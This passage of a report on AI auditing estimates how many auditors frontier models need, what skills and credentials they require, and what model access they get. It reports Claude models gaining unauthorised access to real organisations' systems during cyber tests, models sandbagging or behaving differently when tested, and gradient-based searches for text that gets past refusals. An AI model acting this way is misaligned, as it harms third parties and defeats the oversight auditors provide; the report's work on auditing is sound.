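American AI revenue is now far above $25 billion, and the top-down estimate rises in proportion. At $100 billion, the two corrected ratios would give about 650 to 720 auditors, and the published aviation ratio about 2,900. At $250 billion, they would give about 1,600 to 1,800 and about 7,200, respectively. These figures are illustrative because total revenue depends heavily on whether one counts only the companies that develop models or also those that sell chips, computing power and applications.

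The work has probably not grown this much. If a developer sells the same model to ten times as many customers, its revenue may rise tenfold, but the auditor still has only one model to test for whether it can help someone make biological weapons. In aviation, by contrast, more revenue usually means more aircraft to inspect.

Some models also need auditing but earn no revenue. Open-weight models such as Beam are free to download, and models that only a developer's own staff use have no customers. A price war would reduce revenue, and therefore this method's estimate of how many auditors are needed, even as more people used the models. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the industry does not necessarily track the demand for audits.

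Revenue is a better guide for sociotechnical risks. More users mean more kinds of use, more complaints and more usage data to study. But even there, the number of users would be a better guide than revenue.

### The bottom-up estimate

For the other method, Stein and colleagues sent a worksheet to people who audit advanced AI. They asked how many people each audit task needs, and for how long, when auditing one new model or one large update, such as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They received 11 replies: three from staff at AI developers, three from regulators' audit teams, three from non-profits and two from universities.

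The published ranges are 80% confidence intervals, so the true figure should fall outside them about one time in five. One column describes practice in the first half of 2024, and the other describes what auditors would need "in 1-3 years" if criticality is high. That period runs from 2025 to mid-2027, which includes the present.

| Task | First half of 2024 | In 1–3 years, if criticality is high |
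|---|---|---|
| Governance: document roles and procedures | 1 FTE for 2–8 weeks | 1–3 FTE for 2–8 weeks |
| Governance: document risks and precautions | 1 FTE for 1–4 weeks | 1–2 FTE for 1–4 weeks |
| Security: test defences | Under 5 FTE for a month | 2–5 FTE for a month |
| Security: judge the results | Under 3 FTE for a month | 1–3 FTE for a month |
| Model: exam-style tests that need manual work | Under 3 FTE for a week | 2–5 FTE for a week |
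| Model: study how people interact with it | Under 5 FTE for a month | 10–100 FTE for a month |
| Model: study its effects on society | 1–5 FTE for a month | 10–100 FTE for a month |
| Model: judge all the evidence | Under 2 FTE for a month | 3–20 FTE for a month |
| Model: coordinate the work | Under 2 FTE for a month | 2–5 FTE for a month |

Two other kinds of model test need 10 to 100 people for a month in the later column. In expert red-teaming, specialists in fields such as biological weapons spend a long time trying to get dangerous help from the model. In elicitation, engineers build tools around the model to find out the most it can do, such as whether it can deceive its overseers or copy itself to another computer.

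The experts expected governance and security audits to take about as many people as before, or slightly more. They expected studies of users and of society to take at least twice as many, and possibly twenty times as many or more. They said the labour depends on how much testing infrastructure already exists, how new the capability is and how deeply the auditor wants to look. They were especially unsure how long it takes to set up a test for a danger that nobody has tested for before.

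Eleven people is a small sample, and a range as wide as 10 to 100 suggests that nobody really knows how many auditors are needed. Several of the respondents also work for organisations that would do the auditing, which may lead them to overestimate the need for auditors. However, the range is consistent with another estimate from Stein and colleagues, who expect up to a dozen auditors to collect evidence on a single threat in the most demanding audits. Covering four or five threats would then take about 50 or 60 people, near the middle of the range.

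The one-month duration is harder to accept, because extra researchers can't shorten a study of emotional dependence. Such a study may reasonably need ten people for six months, but 60 people would not get the same result in one month.

### A worked example

If an auditor runs all four intensive tests (red-teaming, elicitation, the study of users and the study of society) at 10 to 100 person-months each, the tests take 40 to 400 person-months. Judging the evidence adds 3 to 20 and coordination adds 2 to 5, so auditing one model takes 45 to 425 person-months.

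The yearly staff is then

FTE = developers × major releases per developer × person-months per model ÷ 12

Stein and colleagues assume six large developers when they calculate how concentrated the AI market is. If each has four major releases a year, auditors would have 24 models to audit annually and would need 90 to 850 full-time-equivalent staff.

Dividing by 12 leaves no time for holidays. A job advert from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), offers at least 41 days a year for leave, public holidays, training and volunteering, or about 16% of working days. If the experts meant months of actual work, the range becomes roughly 110 to 1,010.

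Governance and security audits hardly change the total. In the later column, they take about 5 to 18 person-months per company, including the smaller tasks of judging and coordination. Auditing six companies once a year would take between two and nine full-time people. Almost all of the uncertainty about staffing therefore comes from the four intensive model tests, and dropping one of these tests would save more labour than dropping the governance and security audits altogether.

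#### Why the range is too wide

Adding the low ends together and the high ends together exaggerates the spread of the total. Each of the four tests has about a 10% chance of taking more than 100 person-months. If the amounts of work are independent, the chance that all four take that much is about one in 10,000. Usually a test that takes a lot of work will be partly offset by one that takes little.

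To see how much this matters, assume that the amounts of staff time are independent and that each follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve stretched to the right) with 80% of its probability inside the experts' range. The 80% range for the total is then about 100 to 340 person-months per model, with a median of about 180. If the uncertainty is about how much staff time a typical model needs, auditing 24 models would take 200 to 680 FTE.

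The low end more than doubles, while the high end falls by only a fifth. So anyone who quotes "90 to 850" and plans for a number near 90 is much more optimistic than they may realise.

The costs are also unlikely to be independent. The same experts supplied all the ranges, so if they misjudged how hard it is to hire, or how difficult the newest models are to test, their estimates for all four tests will be wrong in the same direction. If the costs were perfectly correlated, adding the ends of the ranges would be correct, and the total would be 90 to 850. The true range is probably somewhere between the two.

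#### Work that auditors can reuse

The example also charges every model the full price, although auditors can use many of their tests more than once. If B is the labour of building the tests and m the labour of applying them to one of n models, then

FTE = (B + n × m) ÷ 12

If no work can be reused between models, auditing 24 models at 180 person-months each takes 360 FTE. If 80% of the labour goes into building tests that work for every model, the shared work (B) is 144 person-months and the work per model (m) is 36, so the same 24 models need only 84 FTE. Nobody has measured this share for a full audit, so 80% is just an illustration, but it reduces the staff needed by more than a factor of four.

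The share surely differs between tests. A study of how people respond to one chatbot's personality is harder to reuse than a set of biology questions, which auditors can easily reuse until models get nearly all of them right. Auditors also have to replace old tests, and this takes more work for the newest capabilities. AISI's advert describes models that can work independently for days, so a realistic test of such a model may need tasks that would take a skilled person days. Auditors could save labour by letting AI agents build some of the tests, though somebody would still have to check the agents' work. The experts could hardly have accounted for this saving in early 2024.

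### Four models in seven weeks

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. At that pace, a developer would release about 30 models a year, whereas in 2024 four major releases a year seemed a generous estimate.

Seven busy weeks in autumn are not a year, so the 2026 figures below are scenarios rather than a count of every release.

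| Scenario | Models a year | FTE, adding range ends | FTE, independent costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six developers with four releases each | 24 | 90–850 | 200–680 |
| Google DeepMind at its autumn pace, the other five with four each | 50 | 190–1,770 | 420–1,420 |
| All six at Google DeepMind's autumn pace | 180 | 675–6,375 | 1,500–5,100 |
| As in the second row, but only one in four Google DeepMind releases needs a full audit | 27 or 28 | 100–970 | 230–780 |

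The last row is the most realistic of the three 2026 scenarios. Developers often release cheaper or faster versions of a model that add little to what it can do, and the experts' estimates were for audits of much larger advances. A screening test could show which versions need further auditing. If three out of four don't, Google DeepMind's burst of releases barely changes the total.

The rule for what counts as a major release therefore affects the staffing estimate about as much as the experts' guesses about labour. Auditors have to write this rule carefully, because some developers will call a model a minor update if that lets them avoid a full audit. A count of public releases also misses the models that developers use only internally.

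Yearly averages also understate how many auditors are needed at peak times. If all four Google DeepMind models had needed full audits before release, the work would have occupied about 110 to 1,050 people for those seven weeks. That is more than the first scenario requires for all six developers over a whole year, and most of those people would have had much less to do in December. Keeping staff for such peaks is difficult as much because of the pace of releases as because of the number of people needed.

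Several governments may also want to audit the same model. If the United States, the EU and the UK each ran a full audit instead of sharing the results, the world would need three times as many auditors to learn much the same things.

Both methods give estimates in the hundreds, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the methods count different things. The top-down estimate covers only a public body's staff, while the bottom-up estimate covers all the labour, regardless of employer. If private firms or developers did half the work, the bottom-up estimate should be twice the top-down one. The ranges are so wide that they would overlap even then.

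The bottom-up method is still better for planning, because an auditor can replace the guesses in it with records. From its first day, a new body should log the hours it spends on building tests, running them, judging the evidence, and coordinating, each separately, and note which tests it could reuse. After three or four audits, its own averages will be more useful than a range that 11 people supplied in 2024. It could then request funding for a specific number of full audits and screenings, and tell its government what it will leave out if it gets less.

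### How many people there are now

AISI calls itself the world's largest and best-funded team dedicated to understanding the risks of advanced AI. It has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy, operations and strategy staff. If that description is right, every other organisation outside the AI companies, including non-profits such as METR, has fewer people doing this work.

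Not all of the 100 are auditors. Some of AISI's teams test models' ability to help with cyberattacks, evade control or influence people. Others look for solutions, such as ways to make AI behave as its developers intend or to make society more resilient. Both kinds of work need technical staff, and some people probably do both.

The American counterpart is much smaller. The government recently renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). It has also lost staff and has no permanent leader. In September, neither its team that assesses frontier models nor its team that manages partnerships was hiring, according to the careers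 page of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026).

| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | £66 million | $10 million |
| Technical staff | Over 100, including researchers who don't audit | Perhaps a dozen, if it spends as much per person as AISI |
| Hiring | Recruiting in August 2026 | Assessment and partnerships teams not hiring in September 2026 |
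| Funding announced or proposed | An additional £120 million, announced in October 2026 | Close to $100 million a year, in the view of one member of Congress |

The estimate of a dozen people at CAISSI is only inferred from its budget. It could employ several times as many if it spent less than AISI on computing power and grants.

Salaries are a small part of what AISI spends. Most of its salary offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. In the middle band, pay and pension contributions come to about £128,000 per person, so 100 such people would cost about £13 million, or a fifth of the budget. The total budget works out at up to £660,000 per technical employee, because it also pays for other staff, computing power and grants to outside researchers. A government that budgets only for salaries will therefore have auditors who can't run many tests. For the worked example's middle figure of 360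 FTE, salaries and pensions would cost about £46 million a year, but total funding at AISI's ratio per technical employee would be nearly £240 million.

AISI's staff could not complete all 24 audits in the worked example. If 100 people did nothing but full audits, they would have 1,200 person-months a year, enough for four to 12 audits at 100 to 340 person-months per model. A dozen people at CAISI could complete about one. Both bodies can look at more models than this because they run narrower tests than the full set in the example.

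IFP, an American think tank, says that policymakers already get few briefings on AI because of "a lack of expert capacity" at CAISI, and that important questions about weaknesses in the government's own AI systems go unanswered. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed at a January hearing that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). NIST's June budget slides (2026) include a $17 million increase for AI in fiscal 2027, but the agency also has other AI research to fund.

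Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the center in law, thinks it needs much more funding, close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. At AISI's cost per person, that would support about 125 technical staff. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the additional £120 million for AISI without specifying the period it covers. Spread over three years, it would pay for about 60 more technical staff at the current ratio.

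If both sums were paid, the two bodies would together have about 285 technical staff, near the bottom of the range of 200 to 680 FTE needed for six developers with four releases each. To cover those releases, they would have to divide the models between them instead of both testing the same ones, and assign all their researchers to audits.

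## Finding and training people with the right skills

If AISI and its American counterpart had 285 technical staff, what they could assess would depend on those people's professions. A virologist can't test whether an intruder could steal a model, and few penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission, could say whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work in a laboratory.

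### Skills for each kind of audit

Stein and colleagues used practitioners' input to match each kind of audit to the professions it needs. The first two columns below follow their list, and the other two add examples.

| Audit | Main professions | Example of the work | Likely mistake without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Compliance auditors | Interview staff to find out whether the safety team has ever delayed a launch | Accept a well-written policy that nobody follows |
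| Security | Penetration testers and other security professionals | Try to reach and copy the files that contain the model | Confirm that a defence exists without checking that it works |
| Exam-style tests | Machine-learning engineers | Run a set of questions and check how the software scores the answers | Mistake a software fault for a lack of ability |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Specialists in the danger, such as virologists or hackers, working with machine-learning engineers | Spend weeks trying to get usable help from the model | Mistake fluent nonsense for expertise |
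| Effects on users and society | Social scientists, some of whom can analyse very large datasets | Follow users for months to see whether they withdraw from friends | Treat a correlation in usage data as proof of cause |

A new body would need more than machine-learning engineers, although they are useful in several rows of the table. Two of the four intensive tests in the earlier staffing estimate are studies of users and of society, at 10 to 100 person-months each. If those ranges are right, social scientists and their support staff would do nearly half the work of a full audit. Governance and security audits would take less than 3% of the labour for a developer with four major releases a year.

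Hardly anyone is good at all five kinds of work. Stein and colleagues advise auditing organisations to specialise in one or two. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations with too little in-house expertise hire subcontractors or form consortia.

### A team for one biological-risk audit

Stein and colleagues allow a dozen people for the most demanding audits of a single threat. Here is one way to fill those places for an audit of whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

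| Role | People | Job | What goes wrong without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor | 1 | Agrees the scope with the developer and writes the conclusion | The team delivers a pile of test results and no judgement |
| Biosecurity analyst | 1 | Works out who might attempt an attack and what currently stops them | The team tests textbook knowledge, which is easy to score, and ignores the steps where novices usually fail |
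| Laboratory biologists | 3 | Write questions, interrogate the model and judge its advice | Nobody can tell a workable method from one that only sounds right |
| Machine-learning engineers | 3 | Build tools around the model and get the best performance out of it | The team tests a badly configured model and underestimates it |
| Safeguards tester | 1 | Looks for ways round the model's refusals | The team mistakes a refusal for an inability |
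| Statistician | 1 | Sets the sample sizes in advance and calculates the margins of error | The team runs a trial that is too small to detect a real danger |
| Manager of human trials | 1 | Recruits novices, obtains ethical approval and runs a comparison group without AI | The team can't separate the model's help from what novices could find by themselves |
| Information-security officer | 1 | Controls who sees the questions and any dangerous answers | The questions end up in training data, and later models answer them from memory |

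The team needs three biologists because a virologist may know little about bacteria, or about how an attacker would spread a disease. Having several also lets two of them mark the same answers independently. If they often disagree, the scoring guide is too vague.

Some gaps in an audit's staffing or design bias its results in a predictable direction. A team without engineers or a safeguards tester will usually make the model look safer than it is. If there is no comparison group, the team will tend to overstate the danger, because it will credit the model with everything the novices achieved. Reflection's trial of Beam had no comparison group and only ten people per model, so a statistician and an experienced trial manager would probably have improved it more than another biologist.

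A small body could start with four people: a lead auditor who also does the threat analysis, a biologist, an engineer who also tests safeguards, and a statistician. They would have to leave out the human trial and say so in their report. Biologists do most of their work at the beginning and end of an audit, so a body that can't afford three could hire one and pay two others by the day.

### How many of the staff should be technical?

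Stein and colleagues also estimated the share of technical specialists on the staff of other regulators. They report that specialists make up over 70% of the teams that review medical devices in the US, and argue that regulators that mainly oversee private auditors can rely more on generalists. The detailed figures support this less well than the summary suggests.

| Industry | Who does most of the auditing | Technical share | Basis for the estimate |
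|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Regulator | Near 100% | Every type of job on the careers page was technical |
| Aviation | Regulator | 86% | Staff categories in a workforce plan |
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | Regulator | At least 50% | A statement that recruitment "focuses" on engineers, scientists and security professionals |
| Large online platforms (EU) | Regulator, with outside help | 20% | An advert for 50 recruits |
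| Company accounts | Private auditors | 86% | Six of seven types of job on a website |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Private auditors | 80% | Eight of ten types of job on a website |
| Radio devices | Private auditors | 28% | An assumption about managers, plus LinkedIn profiles |
| Credit ratings | Private auditors | 5% | A description of the office's activities |

The average is 64% for the four regulators that do much of the auditing themselves and 50% for the four that mainly oversee others. With only eight cases, that difference means very little. Credit ratings and radio devices fit the expected pattern, while company accounts and power grids contradict it.

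The 20% figure for online platforms also seems to be wrong. The EU advertised 40 specialist posts and ten assistant posts, and Stein and colleagues assumed that half of the specialist posts were technical. That makes 20 technical posts out of 50, or 40%.

Counting types of job doesn't show how many people do each one. If a careers page lists one kind of engineer and one kind of lawyer, the technical share is 50%, even if the regulator employs 90 engineers and ten lawyers. "Technical" also means a specialist in the regulator's own subject, so accountants count as technical staff in the accounting row. An AI auditor would learn little by copying any of these percentages. It should list the audits it plans to do and the roles each one needs.

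### Why the right people are hard to hire

#### Pay

Stein and colleagues used average salaries in 2024 to gauge how scarce each skill was. Deep-learning engineers averaged $150,000 to $182,000, depending on the job site, cybersecurity specialists about $120,000, and financial accountants $85,000 to $95,000. These averages cover all kinds of employers, and the leading AI companies pay much more. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI commonly advertised research-engineering jobs with base salaries above $300,000, plus shares. By contrast, AISI's usual salary range goes up to £145,000, or about $190,000 at $1.30 to the pound.

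The pay gap is a serious problem for hiring machine-learning engineers. It matters less for virologists and social scientists, who would usually otherwise work at a university or hospital rather than an AI company. Only three of the 12 people in the sample team are machine-learning engineers, so paying each of them an extra £100,000 a year would cost £300,000 before pension contributions. At AISI's total budget of up to £660,000 per technical employee, the whole team costs nearly £8 million, so the supplement would add about 4%. Public-sector pay rules and colleagues' resentment are probably bigger obstacles than the money.

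Stein and colleagues are fairly optimistic that public bodies can build the skills they need. They cite research suggesting that these bodies have done so historically, even when they had to compete with private employers. But they warn that public bodies may struggle to get niche expertise quickly.

#### Security clearances

Stein and colleagues want auditors to hold security clearances before they examine the internals of highly capable models. A clearance can take months, and governments often restrict the higher levels to citizens or long-term residents, which excludes many AI researchers. If a clearance takes six months and the typical recruit leaves after two years, that person can't do the most sensitive work for a quarter of their time in the job.

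Recruits can start learning while they wait. Stein and colleagues recommend developing tests on open models and then transferring them to closed ones. A new engineer could practise on an open-weight model such as Beam, without needing confidential information or the developer's permission, and bring working tests to the first confidential audit.

#### Shares in the companies under audit

Former employees of AI companies are among the most competent candidates, and many of them own shares in their old employer. Someone with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 if a critical audit report lowered the share price by 5%. Assigning that person to audit a competitor doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because bad news about a competitor could make the shares more valuable.

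Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit roles in either direction. Certifiers of companies' management systems already have a similar rule. Under the international requirements, reproduced in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, the usual safeguard is to wait at least two years before using a consultant to audit a company they advised on its management system.

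A two-year ban on all auditing would waste much of what a former employee knows about current models. A ban on auditing only the former employer is less restrictive, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest created by any shares they still hold in that company. The simplest remedy is to require new staff to sell their shares. Those who can't sell could still help write tests that apply equally to every developer, as long as colleagues without shares review the tests and judge the results.

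### Does training help auditors find more problems?

AI auditing is too new to have good evidence on how to find and train auditors, but factory auditing has some. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out all of them between 2004 and 2009, mostly for brands that wanted to know whether their suppliers used child labour, underpaid workers or blocked fire exits.

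Short and colleagues counted the violations in each audit report, 6.5 on average. Every factory in the sample had at least two audits, so they could compare different teams' reports on the same factory. This matters because the company might send its best people to the worst factories. They also adjusted for the number of auditors, the year, who paid and how many audits the factory had already had. Leaving out most of these adjustments, their model is

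ln(expected violations) = factory effect + 0.07T − 0.004T² + 0.02C + …

where T is the number of years that the team's longest-serving member had worked for the auditing company, and C is the highest number of auditing-skills courses that any member had completed.

| Difference between teams | Change in reported violations |
|---|---|
| One more auditing-skills course | 2% more |
| Longest-serving member has five years' service instead of one | About 20% more (calculated from the model) |
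| A member with a graduate degree | No detectable effect |
| Training in a particular certification standard | No detectable effect |
| A member who has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All women instead of all men | 6% more |
| Men and women instead of all men | 7% more |
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |

The courses taught practical skills, such as how to interpret national labour laws and how to detect a manipulated payroll. It would take about seven more courses to find one more violation per audit. Experience made a larger difference. In the model, the benefit of longer service peaks at about nine years, though this figure is rough because the published coefficients are rounded.

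#### How far the results carry over

An auditor may report more violations because the audit was better or because they wrote up every trivial fault. Short and colleagues had no independent record of what was wrong in each factory to check the reports against. But they cite earlier research in which new government inspectors were pickier than experienced ones, which makes it less likely that experienced auditors reported more because they were fussier.

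The company also did not assign auditors at random. Its managers said assignments depended on language, availability and the need for a qualified leader. But keen employees may take more courses, and they might have found more violations even without the training. Short and colleagues used the average training and experience in the local office to predict each team's training and experience, and got results statistically indistinguishable from their original ones. This makes it less likely that keenness explains the findings, but doesn't rule it out.

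The results apply best to AI governance audits, in which the auditor also compares a company's conduct with written rules. They apply less well to tests for dangerous capabilities, because factory auditors answered yes-or-no questions from a common list, while AI auditors often have to work out what to ask. The finding on degrees applies least of all, because years of laboratory training surely help an auditor judge advice on growing a virus, even though a master's degree may not help an auditor notice a locked fire exit.

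Even so, an AI auditor should probably spend its training budget on short courses about specific ways audits go wrong. One course could teach staff to recognise when a model has seen the test questions before, and another when it is underperforming on purpose. The stray dollar sign in the Beam tests would be good teaching material.

Keeping experienced people may be worth more than training new ones. In the factory model, replacing a team's five-year veteran with someone who has served one year reduces the number of violations the team reports by about 17%, as much as roughly nine training courses would add. The UK government founded AISI in November 2023, so its longest-serving staff have about three years' experience there. If they leave for AI companies, AISI will lose some of the most experienced AI auditors in the world, which is another reason to pay engineers a supplement.

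### Do credentials show that an auditor is competent?

#### ISO/IEC 42006

ISO (2025), the international standards organisation, published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 as a standard for bodies that certify AI management systems. These systems are the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI, and a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes what they should contain. Europe may soon adopt ISO/IEC 42006. The draft European version, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026), was open for public comment until 10 October.

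As NABCB reproduces the clauses, each auditor must have:

- education or professional training equivalent to a university level
- four or more years of full-time, hands-on work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work connected with AI
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
- experience of at least ten audit days or three management-system audits in the past five years, under a more experienced auditor's supervision
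- current knowledge of AI and auditing.

The team as a whole, though not each member, must also understand machine learning, bias, data quality and impact assessment, and be able to trace a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. Team leaders need more experience, but during a transition period until 2027 they can qualify with audits of information-security management instead of AI management.

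These are reasonable requirements for a governance audit, but none of them concerns testing a model for dangerous capabilities. A year of work on a shop's recommendation system would count as a year related to AI, and three days of training aren't enough to make an IT manager a biosecurity expert. A company's certificate must state that it does not authorise product labelling, which is a useful warning to anyone who reads it as evidence that the company's models are safe.

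The standard also forbids certifiers from outsourcing audits to other organisations, although they may contract individual experts. A certifier could therefore hire a virologist for a few weeks but could not outsource the biology work to a specialist laboratory. Brundage and colleagues' consortia would need different rules.

#### Personal certificates

Individuals can also earn certificates. The *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* from PECB, a company that certifies professionals, describes one for lead auditors of AI management systems. Candidates have three hours to answer 80 multiple-choice questions and need 70% to pass.

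Twelve questions cover the principles of AI and its management, and eight cover the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001. The other 60 are about auditing itself, including how to prepare for, conduct and close an audit. Since the pass mark applies to the exam as a whole, a candidate could in theory get all 20 questions on AI and the standard wrong and still pass with 75%, though this is unlikely in practice.

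To receive the certificate, candidates also need 300 hours of audit work (about eight weeks full time) and five years of professional experience, including two in AI management. These requirements are probably better evidence of competence than the exam. To renew after three years, holders need about 90 hours of relevant activity but don't have to retake the exam, even though AI may have changed a lot by then.

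The certificate is reasonable evidence that someone can organise an audit and document its findings, but not that they can get the best performance out of a model or judge a biological protocol. In the sample team, it would be relevant only to the lead auditor. The factory study by Short and colleagues is a further reason for caution, since it found no detectable effect from training in particular certification standards.

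#### The UK's roadmap

The UK government wants AI assurance (the British term covering audits, testing and certification) to become a recognised profession. In September 2025 its technology department published the *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, which promised to set up a group of experts and professional bodies to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. The department also promised £11 million for new assurance methods.

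The roadmap is a plan for building a profession, so it doesn't certify anyone's ability. Its usefulness for auditing dangerous capabilities will depend on how specific the framework of skills is. An examiner could check whether someone "can design a test of whether a model helps a novice to grow a virus, and state its margin of error", which would describe very few people, whereas "understands AI risk" would describe almost anyone who has attended a course.

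#### Tiered accreditation

The most promising idea is Brundage and colleagues' proposed Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program, which would have tiered certifications, specialty endorsements and ways to hold auditors accountable. They want the AI evaluation field to set it up, and they list it as a way to increase the number of auditors without lowering quality.

A government could learn something about an auditor's skills from an endorsement in biology, for example, that it couldn't learn from a general certificate. The endorsement would have to depend on a practical test, such as a full audit of an open-weight model whose abilities the examiners already know, perhaps with problems they have planted in it. A multiple-choice exam would have the same weakness as the existing certificates.

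The examiners would have to come from the same small group of experts as the auditors. If only 30 people can assess biological risk well and six of them become examiners, a fifth of them will be busy with exams for part of each year. The first examiners would also have nobody to examine them. A new scheme would probably have to accredit a few people based on audits they have already published, and let them examine the rest.

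Endorsements should also expire sooner than PECB's three years. An engineer who could get the best out of the models of early 2024 might be poor at testing agents that work on their own for days, while a virologist's laboratory knowledge stays current much longer. The engineering part of an endorsement might last one year and the biology part five. Until such a scheme exists, anyone hiring an auditor can ask for a past report in the relevant field, find out which parts the candidate personally did, and have an independent specialist read those parts.

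## Obtaining access to models, computing power and time

Even a well-chosen team of specialists can't do much of an audit with only the public chatbot. They need the right version of the model, evidence about the company that developed it, and enough computing power and time to finish their tests. Where no law gives auditors a right to these things, the developer decides how much of each to provide.

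### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an auditor can send a model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including the reasoning text it writes before answering. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. With white-box access, the auditor can see the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and the gradients (how the output would change if any of those numbers changed slightly). The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it further).

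Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, give word probabilities as an example of how deeper access makes results more precise. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box auditor has to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A grey-box auditor can calculate the chance directly:

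log P(answer) = Σ log P(word t | the question and all earlier words)

An auditor needs only one pass through a model to calculate how likely it is to give a particular answer. The auditor has to write down that answer beforehand, so this method works for short answers but not for a 20-page laboratory plan.

White-box access helps most with attacks. An auditor can use gradients to search systematically for text that gets past the model's refusals, while a black-box auditor has to try one wording after another. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that questioning did not, but the training examples must not contain the answers, or the auditor will have taught the model the ability they were testing for.

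*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need white-box access, as well as documents, data and the results of the developer's own tests. This additional access matters most when an auditor finds nothing. One successful black-box attack proves that a weakness exists, but 1,000 failed ones may only mean that the auditor didn't think of the right wording. White-box access can also give auditors a model's gradients, though these are no use for studying emotional dependence.

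| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | "The product refused these 500 requests" | "The model doesn't know how to do this" |
| Black-box, without safeguards | "We got this much dangerous help from the model" | "Nobody could get more" |
| Grey-box | "The model gives this answer about once in 10,000 attempts" | "No other answer is dangerous" |
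| White-box | "The model stayed below the threshold even after we fine-tuned it" | "People will use it safely" |
| Documents and staff | "The company followed its own policy for this release" | "The model is safe" |
| Usage data | "Very heavy use grew by 5% in six months" | "The chatbot made these users lonely" |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a report on third-party assessments in August 2025. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) summarises the three jobs that report gives outside assessors: confirming that the developer's own evaluations are sound, testing its claims by independent methods, and adding skills or staff that the developer lacks. Assessors need to see the developer's questions, logs and scoring rules for the first job and to use the model itself for the second, so a developer that offers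 only one of these kinds of access rules out part of the audit.

#### Usage data and the problem of scale

Usage data can be too large for any team to read. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cyber tests. Its staff had scanned about 141,000 transcripts to find them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the gap in August while preparing material for an outside review by METR, before METR had seen the material.

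Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one a minute, a person would need about 90 years of full-time work to read them all. An outside auditor would also have to use AI, preferably another developer's model, and check a random sample by hand, because Claude could have a blind spot for its own misbehaviour.

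### Testing a model without its safeguards

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and run separate programs, called classifiers, that block suspicious questions and answers. A "helpful-only" version of the model doesn't have the trained refusals, and the developer can switch the classifiers off.

A worst-case test requires removing both layers of safeguards, because it measures what the model could do for someone who had got past them. Suppose the public version gives no useful help on any of 50 dangerous tasks. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have it and refuse to share it. If the helpful-only version completes two of the tasks, the danger is small even if the safeguards fail. If it completes 40, safety depends almost entirely on the safeguards, and the auditor should spend the remaining time attacking them. Those attacks require the public version, so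 auditors should ask for both versions.

These tests can cause harm. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network, with the cyber safeguards off and the internet deliberately on, as was AISI's normal practice at the time. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). AISI has since changed that practice. The four incidents that Anthropic found in its own transcripts happened because an evaluation partner had set up the test environment wrongly, so Claude was online although it had been told it was offline.

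Anyone who asks for a model without safeguards should be able to show that they can contain it. At a minimum, they should block all outgoing connections by default and test this by trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment before loading the model. If a task needs web pages, the auditor can supply saved copies.

### What developers have granted since 2024

Charnock and colleagues found some improvement by January 2026. A few evaluators could read models' reasoning, and some had more time. But most still couldn't examine model internals, and the information they received was inconsistent and often impossible to verify. In February 2026, METR began its pilot at four companies and had access to their internal models.

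A larger change came in September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies backed "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic expects them to watch models develop during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to staff, according to its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In October it gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Employee-level access isn't necessarily white-box access, since many employees of an AI company never handle a model's weights.

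Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why it isn't enough to test the finished model just before release:

- A model can do damage inside the company long before the public can use it, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor.
- Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use.
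- Models may recognise that they are in a test and behave differently.

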